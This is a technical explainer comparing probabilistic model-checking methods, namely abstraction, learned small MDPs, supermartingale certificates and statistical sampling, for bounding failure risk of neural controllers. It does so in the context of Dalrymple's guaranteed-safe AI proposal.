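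Once each piece has a single action, MOSAIC computes a box that contains every state reachable from the piece if the action runs once, and another box for when a fault makes it run twice. These boxes become the next abstract states. The adversary chooses the piece and the fault occurs at random, so the result is an MDP, which MOSAIC passes to PRISM.

Bacci and Parker computed the probability of failure within seven steps on a computer with 64 GB of memory. The pendulum model had about 160,000 abstract states, and 50 rounds of refinement raised the number to 225,000. The cart model had up to 75,000. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart.

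Refinement lowered the bounds for many starting positions of the pendulum, and for some the bound fell to zero. Bacci and Parker computed only upper bounds, so it is unknown how far the nonzero bounds lie above the true probabilities. They name lower bounds as future work.

The guarantee also covers only about a seventh of a second, since a step lasts 0.02 seconds in the standard version of the cart benchmark. Training runs lasted up to 1,000 steps. Each box leads to at least two others, one with the fault and one without, so the number of boxes can double with every step. Seven more steps could turn 225,000 abstract states into 29 million.

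The boxes also tend to become less accurate over time, because a box has to contain every state the system can reach and usually contains others as well. If one step rotated a square region by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it would have twice the area, and the next step would start from this larger box.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) reports that Bacci and Parker later extended the approach to controllers that choose their actions at random. States in the same box can then have slightly different action probabilities, which the newer version represents as intervals. It also replaces the boxes with shapes that can have slanted sides.

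### Conditions instead of boxes

Predicate abstraction can form groups of states that aren't boxes. The verifier chooses yes-or-no conditions on the variables, such as "at most three blocks are on the table", and groups together all states that satisfy the same ones. Twenty conditions produce at most 2^20 groups, or about a million, however many states the original model has.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends this method to neural policies in systems with random outcomes. To find out whether one group can lead to others, a solver searches the group for an original state from which the policy's action has those outcomes. The solver has to take every unit of the network into account.

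The program starts with a single condition, whether a state is unsafe, and refines the abstraction from there. It computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state in the abstract model. If that probability is within the permitted limit, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the program collects the most likely unsafe paths in that model until their probabilities add up to more than the limit, then tests whether the real system can follow them.

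Such an alarm can be false for several reasons. The system may be unable to follow a path, or able to follow it only under a different policy. Two paths may also be possible only from different starting states, so their probabilities cannot be added. In each case, the program adds a condition that separates states it should not have merged. The system has finitely many states, so this process must end, but in the worst case it ends only when every state has its own group.

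Paths that the real system can follow also provide a lower bound. Vinzent and colleagues therefore report both bounds, and their program stops when the two are within 0.05 of each other. The table shows some of the 32 test cases. Each network had two hidden layers, and each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

| Task | Units per layer | Probability of reaching an unsafe state | Time |
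|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| Four blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 seconds |
| Four blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| Six blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| Eight blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Transport | 16 | 0.10 to 1 | unfinished |

In the first five tasks, a robot stacks blocks that may fall onto the table, and having too many blocks on the table counts as unsafe. In the transport task, a truck may drop packages.

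The program finished 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of these, the policy fails with probability at least 0.95, so an upper bound of 1 is close enough and requires no abstraction. The other six are the real successes, with bounds at most 0.04 apart. In 13 of the 16 unfinished cases, the upper bound was still 1.

The results don't include state counts, but the number of states was probably not the main obstacle. The same four-block task took 230 times as long with 64 units per layer as with 32. In other cases the program spent most of its time on unsafe paths, and sometimes had to collect more than 10,000 of them. Having to collect many unlikely paths is a particular problem for safety cases, which usually concern rare failures. The lowest upper bound in any of the 32 cases was 0.19, so the experiments give no evidence about policies that fail once in a million runs.

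Vinzent and colleagues also tried five existing model checkers: Storm, PRISM, ePMC, the Modest Toolset and PET. They translated each network into the checkers' input language as an additional component that computes the outputs step by step. For checkers that do not support real-valued variables, they rounded the network's numbers, which can change its decisions. Storm's explicit engine solved one case, with six blocks, in 180 seconds, while the new program needed less than 80. Every other run of the existing checkers ran out of time or memory.

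This comparison somewhat disadvantages the model checkers. Vinzent and colleagues call their translation straightforward, the memory limit was low, and computing the network inside the model adds intermediate states unrelated to the blocks. A checker can avoid these states by running the network outside the model.

### Building only the states a policy visits

COOL-MC, the tool a commenter cited against Dalrymple's plan, takes this approach. It builds its Markov chain outwards from the initial state, so the chain contains only the states the policy can reach. It doesn't merge states, so the answer is exact up to the precision of the numerical method. The network can be of any size.

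COOL-MC always takes the action the network gives the highest probability, but many trained policies sample their actions from the network's probabilities. Gross and Spieker therefore built a successor that includes every action with a probability above zero. They compared the two on small versions of video games, using Storm and 16 GB of memory.

| Game and question | States in the whole model | Random policy: states | Random policy: result | Random policy: time | Likeliest action only: states | Likeliest action only: result | Likeliest action only: time |
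|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, crosses the road | 496 | 496 | 0.7 | 11 seconds | 123 | 0.7 | 2.5 seconds |
| Crazy Climber, ever collides | 40,960 | 40,960 | 1.0 | 1,313 seconds | 8,192 | 0.0 | 146 seconds |
| Avoidance, collides within 100 steps | 15,625 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 seconds | 625 | 0.84 | 1.5 seconds |

In Crazy Climber, checking only the policy's most likely action gives the wrong answer. The simplified policy never collides, but the real one is certain to collide eventually, because it occasionally picks an unlikely action and the game continues until one of these actions causes a collision.

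The policy that picks actions at random reaches every state of the whole model, so the method doesn't reduce the number of states. This will often happen, since networks of this kind usually give every action some probability. The smaller models have exactly 1/25 of the whole model's states in Avoidance and 1/5 in Crazy Climber, as they would if the agent never left its starting square or column. The large saving may therefore be partly because the agent hardly moves.

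Building the model takes nearly all the time, about 0.03 seconds per state in Crazy Climber. At that speed, a billion states would take about a year. Gross and Spieker think a better building process could speed this up.

Fixing the policy removes only the AI system's choices. If the system drives one of the ten cars in the earlier traffic estimate, with 10,000 states per car, fixing its policy can reduce the 10^40 joint states by a factor of at most 10,000, to 10^36, because the other nine drivers still move unpredictably.

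### Learning the small model from experience

So far the verifier has had an exact description of the environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) drop this requirement in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*. They run a trained agent in an unknown environment and learn a small MDP from its interactions.

One neural network turns each continuous state into a short string of bits, used as the abstract state. Some bits record facts that matter to safety, such as whether the pole has fallen, so no abstract state includes both fallen and upright poles. Another network learns how likely each string is to follow another. A third learns a policy that imitates the original agent but takes only the bits as input. The guarantee covers this policy, not the original agent.

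The quality of the small MDP depends on its loss L. For each situation the policy encounters, one compares the true probabilities of the next abstract state with the model's, and takes the largest difference in the probability of any set of abstract states. L is the average of these differences. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, on average over the situations the policy encounters, the discounted probability of an event such as a crash differs between the environment and the small MDP by at most

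L · γ / (1 − γ).

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later events less weight. With γ = 0.99, a crash after 100 steps counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a crash after 500 steps counts less than 1% as much. The proof also assumes that the system keeps returning to the same range of situations, as it does when an agent starts over after each attempt.

The formula adds up the model's chance of going wrong at each step, which is at most L on average. With discounting, the sum is at most L(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = Lγ / (1 − γ). The factor γ / (1 − γ) is 99 for γ = 0.99 and 999 for γ = 0.999, so the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, which is roughly 1 / (1 − γ) steps. Dalrymple and colleagues' rule for errors in a world model has the same effect.

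In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) improved the training, making it up to ten times faster, and tested the method on five standard control tasks with γ = 0.99. The table shows their results. The last column comes from putting the measured loss into the formula.

| Task | Continuous variables | Abstract states | Discounted failure probability in the small MDP | Measured loss | Bound on the difference |
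|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 512 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Car on a hill | 2 | 1,024 | 0 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Two-link pendulum | 6 | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64 |
| Moon lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds is informative. The pole's discounted failure probability is 0.032 in the small MDP, but the proof allows the true value to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With the same losses, the bound would be below 1 only for horizons of at most three steps for the pole and eight for the moon lander.

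The real difference may be much smaller than the bound. The loss counts any wrong prediction of the next group as a complete error, even if the model confuses two neighbouring groups that are equally safe. The imitation policies also performed about as well as the original agents on the real tasks, and sometimes better, so the groups capture much of what matters for control.

### What is proved and what is estimated

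The inequality is a theorem, but nobody knows L exactly because the environment is unknown. Delgrange and colleagues estimate it from runs of the agent. An agent sees only one outcome of each action, so they measure how much probability the model assigned to the outcomes that did not occur. This can overstate the loss. For a fair coin toss, a perfect model assigns probability 0.5 to the side that did not come up, so the measured loss is 0.5 although the true loss is 0. This overstatement probably explains little of the table, because the standard versions of most of these tasks have almost no randomness after the start.

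The agent needs about 22,000 steps to estimate the average loss to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The formula also multiplies this error by 99, which makes it almost 1. A bound of 0.01 requires a loss of about 0.0001, and measuring the loss to within 0.0001 takes about 220 million steps. For the same bound, a horizon ten times as long requires one-tenth the loss and 100 times as many steps.

The bound is also an average over the situations the policy usually encounters. Delgrange and colleagues also prove a bound for individual states in the same group, but it grows as the policy visits those states less often. For two states that the policy visits once in 10,000 steps each, it is 20,000 times the average bound. Dangerous states are often rare, so the guarantee is weakest for the states that matter most in a safety case.

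Someone who can run the agent this often could estimate the crash probability directly from the same runs. The small MDP is useful because they can use it to check other properties later without new runs, but each answer comes with the same bound on the difference.

Calinescu and colleagues' 2025 work on "stochastic world models" relies less on learning. Engineers write the models by hand and estimate only some of the parameters from data. Most of the reported checks, including one of a motion sensor and a lamp that affect each other, take at most about three seconds. A theorem guarantees that the algorithm terminates with the correct result if the underlying solvers are correct. For some circular dependencies, however, the program uses numerical optimisation to search for the best-fitting values, without a hard error bound.

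The estimated numbers are another source of error. In the example of the robot that picks up a coat, the list of measured times begins with 47, 92 and 61 seconds. If these were the only measurements and every attempt succeeded, the model would use their mean of 67 seconds and give a probability of 0.74 that the robot has the coat within 90 seconds. Three measurements can't rule out a true mean of 92 seconds, which would give a probability of 0.62. A model checker that receives only a single estimate can't account for this uncertainty.

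### Whether a small learned model can replace a vast one

Delgrange and colleagues reduced the pole on a cart to 512 abstract states and the moon lander to 16,384. A grid with 100 cells per variable would have 10^8 cells for the pole and 10^16 for the lander. The reduction is so large partly because the tasks are simple. To balance a pole, a controller mainly needs to know which way the pole is falling and how fast, and a few bits are enough for that.

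The experiments also show that a model can be good enough for choosing actions and still be far too coarse for a guarantee. The pole's policy works well with 512 groups, although the loss is 0.40. Lowering the loss might require many more groups. The learned network gives every string of bits a nonzero probability, so each state can lead to every other, and the number of transitions grows with the square of the number of states. With 2^20 states, a policy's transitions would take about 9 TB at 8 bytes each, unless the program recomputes them as needed. A latent space of 160 bits, like Dreamer's, is too large for this method.

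A small abstract model is accurate when the current values of the quantities it tracks largely determine their future values. The share of chargers switched on in a power grid no longer meets this condition when an AI system coordinates the chargers, because the next value then depends on what the system has planned. Whether an accurate small model exists therefore depends on the AI system as well as the grid.

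The commenter who doubted Dalrymple's plan had warned that results would depend on how well a program groups the states. With Bacci and Parker's boxes and Vinzent and colleagues' conditions, a bad grouping makes the bound loose but never wrong. However, these methods require a known environment and apply only to it. A neural network could propose the groups, and a sound method like these could compute the transitions between them from an exact model. This would fit Dalrymple's expectation that AI systems will learn how to divide up the state space, but it doesn't help without an exact model.

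The controllers in these studies are also tiny. The largest that Vinzent and colleagues analysed has two layers of 64 units. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, and verifying such large networks remains a bottleneck. COOL-MC avoids the problem of network size by running the network without analysing its internals, but the verifier then has to list the states one by one again.

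## Proof certificates and sampling: methods that do not list every state

A verifier that works through an abstraction with a million states must still list all of them. Two other approaches avoid listing states. A proof certificate can be a formula that bounds the risk in all states at once. It covers every policy but may be hard to find. Sampling estimates the risk from simulated runs, which is easy to do but covers only the policies simulated.

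### A function that bounds the risk

A certificate for a bound on risk is a function V that assigns every state a number of at least 0 and meets two conditions:

1. V(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state s.
2. For every other state s and every action a available there, Σ P(s, a, t) · V(t) ≤ V(s), where the sum runs over all states t.

The second condition means that the expected value of V never rises in one step, whichever action the controller or adversary chooses. If both conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s0 is at most V(s0).

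To prove this, let the system run under any policy and stop it as soon as it enters an unsafe state. No step raises the average of V, so after n steps the average is still at most V(s0). Let p_n be the probability that the system has entered an unsafe state by then. V is at least 1 in those runs and at least 0 in all others, so its average is at least p_n. Therefore p_n ≤ V(s0) for every n. As n grows, p_n approaches the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so that probability is also at most V(s0).

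For the warehouse robot, V can be 1 for the crash, 0 for home, 0.5 for the aisle and 0.1 for the dock. In the aisle, dashing gives an average of 0.3 and creeping gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, and neither exceeds the aisle's value of 0.5. From the dock, the average is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the dock's value. These four values prove that, from the dock, the robot crashes with probability at most 0.1 under any policy. The conditions also hold with 0.6 for the aisle and 0.12 for the dock, but the bound rises to 0.12. A value of 0.4 for the aisle fails because creeping would give an average of 0.42, which exceeds 0.4.

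The proof never uses the number of states, so it also works when there are infinitely many. Suppose a warehouse has 20 spare batteries and unlimited storage. Each day the stock rises by one with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4, and running out counts as unsafe. Take V(n) = (2/3)^n for a stock of n batteries. V(0) = 1, and for every larger n the average after one day is

0.6 · (2/3)^(n+1) + 0.4 · (2/3)^(n−1) = (2/3)^n · (0.4 + 0.6) = V(n).

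The warehouse therefore runs out with probability at most (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003. If the manager can also choose a better supplier on any day, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average on such a day is about 0.92 · V(n), so the same formula gives this bound however the manager chooses between the suppliers.

Mathematicians call a random quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, and computer scientists often call these functions supermartingale certificates or inductive invariants. In a finite MDP, the maximum reachability probabilities meet both conditions, so every true bound has a certificate, but finding one with a short description is difficult.

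### Certificates that list one number per state

The most direct way to describe V is to list its values. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues use such lists in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) to catch errors in model checkers, which can come from programming mistakes, unsound algorithms, rounding or faulty outside software. A separate program checks the conditions for each state using exact fractions. They proved this checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, software for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The step that turns a model description into a list of states remains unverified.

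Lower bounds need more than the reversed condition. If the robot can wait in the aisle forever, a value of 1 for the aisle satisfies the reversed condition because waiting leaves the value unchanged, even though the true maximum is 0.5. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number per state, which bounds the distance to the target along the actions that justify the first number. Waiting never brings the robot closer to a crash, so the false value fails the check.

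Researchers added certificates to Storm and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, with 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes for each run. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, because rounding a value the wrong way in its last digit can violate a condition the certificate must meet. Rounding in the safe direction and taking smaller steps helped. In the process, the researchers also found bugs in their own implementation.

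Generating the certificates took up to about four times as long as ordinary model checking. It usually finished within a minute for models with up to 10^5 states, but usually ran out of time for models with more than 10^7. The verified checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for a million states and spent much of that time reading the file. Certificates of this kind make a result more trustworthy, but they don't make it feasible to verify larger models, because the certificate takes at least as much memory as the values in value iteration.

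### Certificates written as formulas

A formula that gives a valid V(s) for every state can replace the list. In *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants*, Batz, Chen and colleagues (2022) search for formulas that are linear in a program's variables, or linear on each of several regions. Their main example is a version of the retransmission protocol that sends 8 million packets and has about 80 million states. Each attempt fails with probability 0.001, and the transmission fails if ten attempts in a row fail.

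The search starts from a template with unknown coefficients:

V = α · sent + β · fail + γ,

where "sent" counts the packets delivered and "fail" counts the latest failures in a row. The program, cegispro2, first guesses 0 for all three coefficients. A solver then looks for any state that breaks a condition and finds one with 7,999,999 packets sent and nine failures in a row. From there, the transmission fails with probability 0.001, but V is 0. This counterexample becomes a constraint on the coefficients, and the program guesses again. After six such constraints, it finds a formula that proves a failure probability of at most 0.9, without ever building the model.

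The bound of 0.9 is extremely loose. A given packet fails ten times in a row with probability 0.001^10 = 10^-30, so the transmission fails with probability of about 8 × 10^-24. Batz and colleagues note that no formula with this template can prove even a bound of 0.8. A different kind of formula does much better. Take

V = 10^(−3 · (10 − fail)) + (8,000,000 − sent) · 10^-30.

The first term is the probability that the current packet fails for good, and the second adds a failure probability of 10^-30 for each later packet. V is at least 1 after ten failures in a row, and a short calculation shows that its average stays constant while the protocol runs. Its starting value, about 8 × 10^-24, is therefore an upper bound on the risk, and it almost equals the true risk. A linear formula can't express V because the risk grows a thousandfold with each failure.

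To get tighter bounds, cegispro2 divides the states into regions and looks for a separate linear formula in each. Batz and colleagues compared it with Storm on small programs, with 8 GB of memory and two hours per run. Each program had one or more bounds to prove, and the table shows the times for the loosest and tightest bounds.

| Program | States | Storm | cegispro2, loosest bound | cegispro2, tightest bound |
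|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two counters | 10^6 | 11 seconds | out of time | – |
| Network address protocol | 10^8 | no result | under 1 second | 63 seconds |
| Retransmission protocol | 10^10 | no result | 11 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Chain | 10^12 | no result | 1 second | 82 minutes |
| Retransmission, many settings at once | 1.6 × 10^14 | no result | 8 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Address protocol, many settings at once | 10^16 | no result | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |

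For the tightest bound on the chain, the program used only 503 counterexamples from 10^12 states, and its certificate has 23 linear pieces. But the chain is almost trivial: a counter runs up to 10^12 and each step fails with the same tiny probability, so a pocket calculator is enough to find the answer. The method failed on the much smaller model with two counters, where a fair coin decides which counter goes up until one of them reaches 1,000. The probability that a particular counter gets there first depends on the difference between the two and changes steeply where they are nearly equal, so a certificate probably needs too many linear pieces.

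The comparison is somewhat unfair to Storm. Storm had to calculate in exact fractions, which probably explains why it also failed on a model with 100,000 states. The times for cegispro2 come from the fastest of three search strategies, and a user would not know in advance which to choose.

### PrIC3 and the need to generalise

*PrIC3* (Batz, Junges and colleagues, 2020), an earlier program by an overlapping team, builds its certificate step by step. It adapts IC3, a successful algorithm for checking non-probabilistic hardware. PrIC3 keeps a series of functions, the k-th of which bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. Whenever a bound at the start state is too high, PrIC3 lowers the values of the successor states. If two consecutive functions become equal, that function is a certificate.

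Lowering the values requires guessing how to divide a state's limit among its successors. If a state's value may be at most 0.5 and it has two equally likely successors, their limits could be 0.5 each, or 0.9 and 0.1. PrIC3 bases these guesses on a rough estimate of the risk, which can come from simulation or a few rounds of value iteration. A bad estimate can make PrIC3 fail on a safe system, so an outer loop improves the estimate and reruns the algorithm.

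Changing one state at a time would take too long on a large model. PrIC3 therefore fits a curve through a few states and applies it to all states that differ only in one variable. Without this step, it proved no bounds on models with more than about 1,000 states. Using it, PrIC3 proved in six seconds that a chain with 10^12 states fails with probability at most 0.4 (the true probability is 0.394). Storm could not solve this model within 15 minutes and 8 GB of memory.

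On most models, however, Storm was far faster. It solved a retransmission protocol with about 1,000 states in under 0.1 seconds. The true probability was 0.035, but every version of PrIC3 failed to prove a bound of 0.1 within 15 minutes. PrIC3's performance was also hard to predict. On one model with 10^7 states and a true probability of 0.00026, it proved a bound of 0.00027 in under five minutes but could not prove the much looser bound of 0.004.

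These experiments show that the number of states matters little when a simple formula fits the risk. They don't show how often that happens in practice, because most of the largest test models are variations on a counter that runs for a long time. Much of the size of the retransmission protocol that Hartmanns and Hermanns checked from disk comes from a clock, so a formula might handle it too. The Ethernet model grows because of its parallel parts, and none of these tests resembles it.

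A model made of parallel parts might still have a short certificate, because the sum of several certificates is also a certificate. In the traffic estimate, ten road users have 10^40 joint states. If the AI system drives one of the cars, a function V_i can bound its risk of colliding with the i-th other road user, using only the states of those two. The nine functions have 10^8 values each and take 7.2 GB in total. Their sum bounds the risk of any collision, provided that each function meets the certificate conditions for every manoeuvre the AI system might make because of the other eight road users. This is hard to achieve, since swerving away from one car can bring another closer.

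### Polynomials and neural networks

For programs whose rules are polynomials, *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) uses linear or semidefinite programming to search for polynomial certificates. The semidefinite method replaces "this expression is at least 0 in every state" with a condition a solver can handle, such as the expression being a sum of squares. For instance, x² − 2x + 1 is never negative because it equals (x − 1)². A polynomial of degree 4 has 1,001 coefficients for ten variables and 10,626 for twenty, while a grid with 100 cells per variable would have 10^20 and 10^40 cells. The search grows much more slowly than the grid, but it succeeds only if a polynomial of the chosen degree can prove the bound.

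A neural network can represent more complicated functions. One program trains a network to meet the two conditions on sampled states, and another tries to prove that they hold everywhere. If the proof fails, the states where it failed become new training examples. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites several papers on this approach, including one in which Badings and colleagues use logarithmic certificates. Logarithms help when the risk is small. To prove that the risk is at most one in a million, V has to rise from 10^-6 at the start to 1 at the unsafe states, but its logarithm only rises from about −14 to 0.

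The proof takes the most computation. A common method checks that the second condition holds with some margin at each point of a grid, then uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change to cover the space between points. The number of checks still grows exponentially with the number of variables, but the program can discard each point after checking it, so memory is no longer the limit. With 100 points per variable and a million checks per second, five variables take less than three hours, but ten would take about three million years. A coarser grid is enough wherever the margin is large, which can greatly reduce the number of checks. Even so, a neural certificate only partly avoids listing states, because the verifier has to cover the whole space to prove that the network is right.

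The theory can also contain mistakes. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026), on models with unknown probabilities, cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan titled "Almost-sure safety guarantees of stochastic zero-control barrier functions do not hold". Barrier functions are closely related to the certificates described here. Machine-checked proofs, such as the one Chatterjee and colleagues wrote in Isabelle/HOL, protect against such mistakes.

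### Whether AI can find the proofs

Dalrymple expected that AI would have to help search for proofs. Certificates suit this plan because a program can check them, so no one has to trust whoever found them. AI systems can already prove mathematical theorems formally, and a small program checks each proof line by line. Proving a bound on risk is a similar task, but it differs in several ways.

Mathematicians usually try to prove statements they believe to be true, but a bound on the risk of an AI system may be false, and a failed search doesn't reveal whether the system is too dangerous or the certificate is too hard to find. The bound also has to be tight enough to be useful. A proof that the retransmission protocol fails with probability at most 0.9 is correct but worthless, so the AI has to find a function that is nearly as small as the true risk. Finally, a theorem that interests mathematicians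 often has a proof that people can write down, but a large irregular model may have no certificate much shorter than its list of states. The worst-case complexity of the problem makes it very unlikely that every model has a short certificate.

When a proposed certificate is wrong, the solver returns a particular state where it fails, which is more specific feedback than most failed proofs provide. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, used this feedback with OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o1-mini and o3-mini. The language model proposes a condition that should hold every time a C program goes through a loop, the solver Z3 looks for a counterexample, and the language model tries again if Z3 finds one. They conclude that such models can help automate this work, which earlier methods had managed only for some of the standard test programs. Newer models would probably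 do better.

But those programs are small and contain no probabilities. The missing step is to go from yes-or-no conditions to functions that track risk closely. A person who understands the retransmission protocol can write down its two-term formula in a few minutes, although cegispro2 cannot express it. A language model could plausibly write formulas like this for many models whose structure has a simple explanation. Checking such formulas automatically can be harder than checking linear ones. In PrIC3, high-degree polynomials drastically slowed the solver, so Batz and colleagues replaced them with linear pieces in one version. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) gives an automatic method for checking a proposed upper bound on a loop from a single pass through it.

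If an AI system found a tight certificate for a model that has many interacting parts and that no existing tool can solve, that would be strong evidence for the plan. The experiments described here fall far short of this.

### How many runs sampling needs

Statistical model checking uses sampling instead of searching for a proof. It simulates the model repeatedly and estimates the probability of an event from the share of runs in which the event occurs. The simulator stores only the current state and chooses the next one at random. For Dreamer's 2^160 combinations, that state takes 160 bits.

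The number of runs depends on the required accuracy but not on the number of states. For an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ,

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs are enough, whatever the true probability is. An error of 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million runs. At a thousand runs per second, this takes half an hour for a model with four states or with 10^40, if the runs are equally long. The formula covers the worst case, a true probability near 0.5. For a probability near 0.1, about 350,000 runs would do.

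Ruling out small risks takes far more runs. If n runs produce no failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 10^-9 therefore takes about 3 × 10^9 runs without a failure. At the same speed, this takes 35 days on one processor core or 50 minutes on a thousand.

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999999% multiplies the number of failure-free runs needed by only about seven. For a system without choices, a statistical result can therefore be so reliable that a programming error in the simulator is a greater worry than an unlucky sample. Most statistical methods deal with events before a deadline, because each run must end, and a run in which an event hasn't happened yet doesn't show that it never will.

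### Why choices break the method

A simulator needs an action at every step, so sampling requires a rule for choosing actions. Suppose the warehouse has 40 junctions in a row. At each one, either the left or the right turn leads to the next junction, and the other leads safely home. A robot that takes the onward turn at all 40 junctions falls down a staircase. The model has only 42 states, and value iteration finds in about 40 rounds that the worst policy falls with probability 1. A robot that chooses at random falls with probability 2^-40, or about 10^-12. The chance of seeing a fall in 1.8 million random runs is about one in 600,000.

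*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways for simulators to settle choices. Some tools choose at random in every state. Others draw many policies at random and simulate each one, which fails on the 40 junctions for the same reason. Both methods can only estimate a lower bound on the maximum probability. A safety case needs an upper bound, because the worst policy may be far more dangerous than any the tool has tried.

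Brázdil and colleagues give an algorithm that produces statistical upper and lower bounds on the maximum, even when it can only observe the system and doesn't know the transition probabilities. They present it mainly as proof that such bounds are possible. It stores a fixed number of values for each state and action, so its memory use grows with the number of states and actions.

### Rare events and partial exploration

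Importance splitting reduces the number of simulation runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure by dividing the path to the failure into stages. Suppose a failure requires a queue to pass nine levels, and the system reaches each level from the previous one with probability 0.1, so the failure probability is 10^-9. A simulator that starts 10,000 runs at each stage estimates each stage's probability with a relative standard error of 3%, and their product with a relative standard error of about 9%. This takes 90,000 short runs instead of billions, but someone has to know which levels lead to the failure.

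Importance sampling makes the failure more likely in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If a component fails with probability 10^-6, the simulator can raise this to 0.1 and count each failure as 10^-5 of a failure. But if the system can also fail in a way nobody thought of, with probability 10^-4, a thousand runs have a 90% chance of missing it. The estimate is then about 10^-6, which looks precise but is a hundred times too low. Andriushchenko and colleagues included a category for rare events in the 2023 QComp competition. Ragtimer, one of the tools in that category, computes lower bounds for chemical reactions, but a lower bound would again not be enough for a safety case.

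Partial exploration uses simulated runs to decide which states to build, then computes guaranteed bounds on them, with lower bounds starting at 0 and upper bounds at 1, as in interval iteration. Brázdil and colleagues' algorithm for known models updates the bounds of the states on each run and stops when the two bounds at the start state are close enough. If the runs favour the actions with the highest upper bounds, the robot gets through the 40 junctions to the staircase after at most 41 runs, because each wrong turn leads home, where the upper bound is 0, and later runs take the other turn. For some models, the algorithm builds only a small fraction of the states, but it saves little when an adversary can steer the system into many different regions that all look dangerous.

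### The kind of guarantee each method gives

A certificate has the form that guaranteed-safe AI proposals require. Anyone can audit it, and it gives an upper bound that holds for every policy in the model. It can also treat people as adversaries, although the bound may then become too loose. The main obstacle is finding a tight enough certificate. Learned simulators can add another obstacle, because condition 2 requires the average over all possible next states, and a simulator that only produces samples doesn't give this average exactly.

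Sampling works unchanged on learned simulators, including ones far too large for every other method. Fixing the AI controller's policy settles the controller's own choices, but the simulator must still assign probabilities to the behaviour of the people and other systems around it. In the aircraft study, the risk depended mainly on the pilot's assumed reaction time. If that value had been wrong, more runs would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

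Sampling therefore does not give a sound upper bound where an adversary can make choices, and it gives only an approximate one elsewhere. It can still help in finding certificates, because a few thousand runs can show that a proposed bound is too low before anyone spends weeks trying to prove it.
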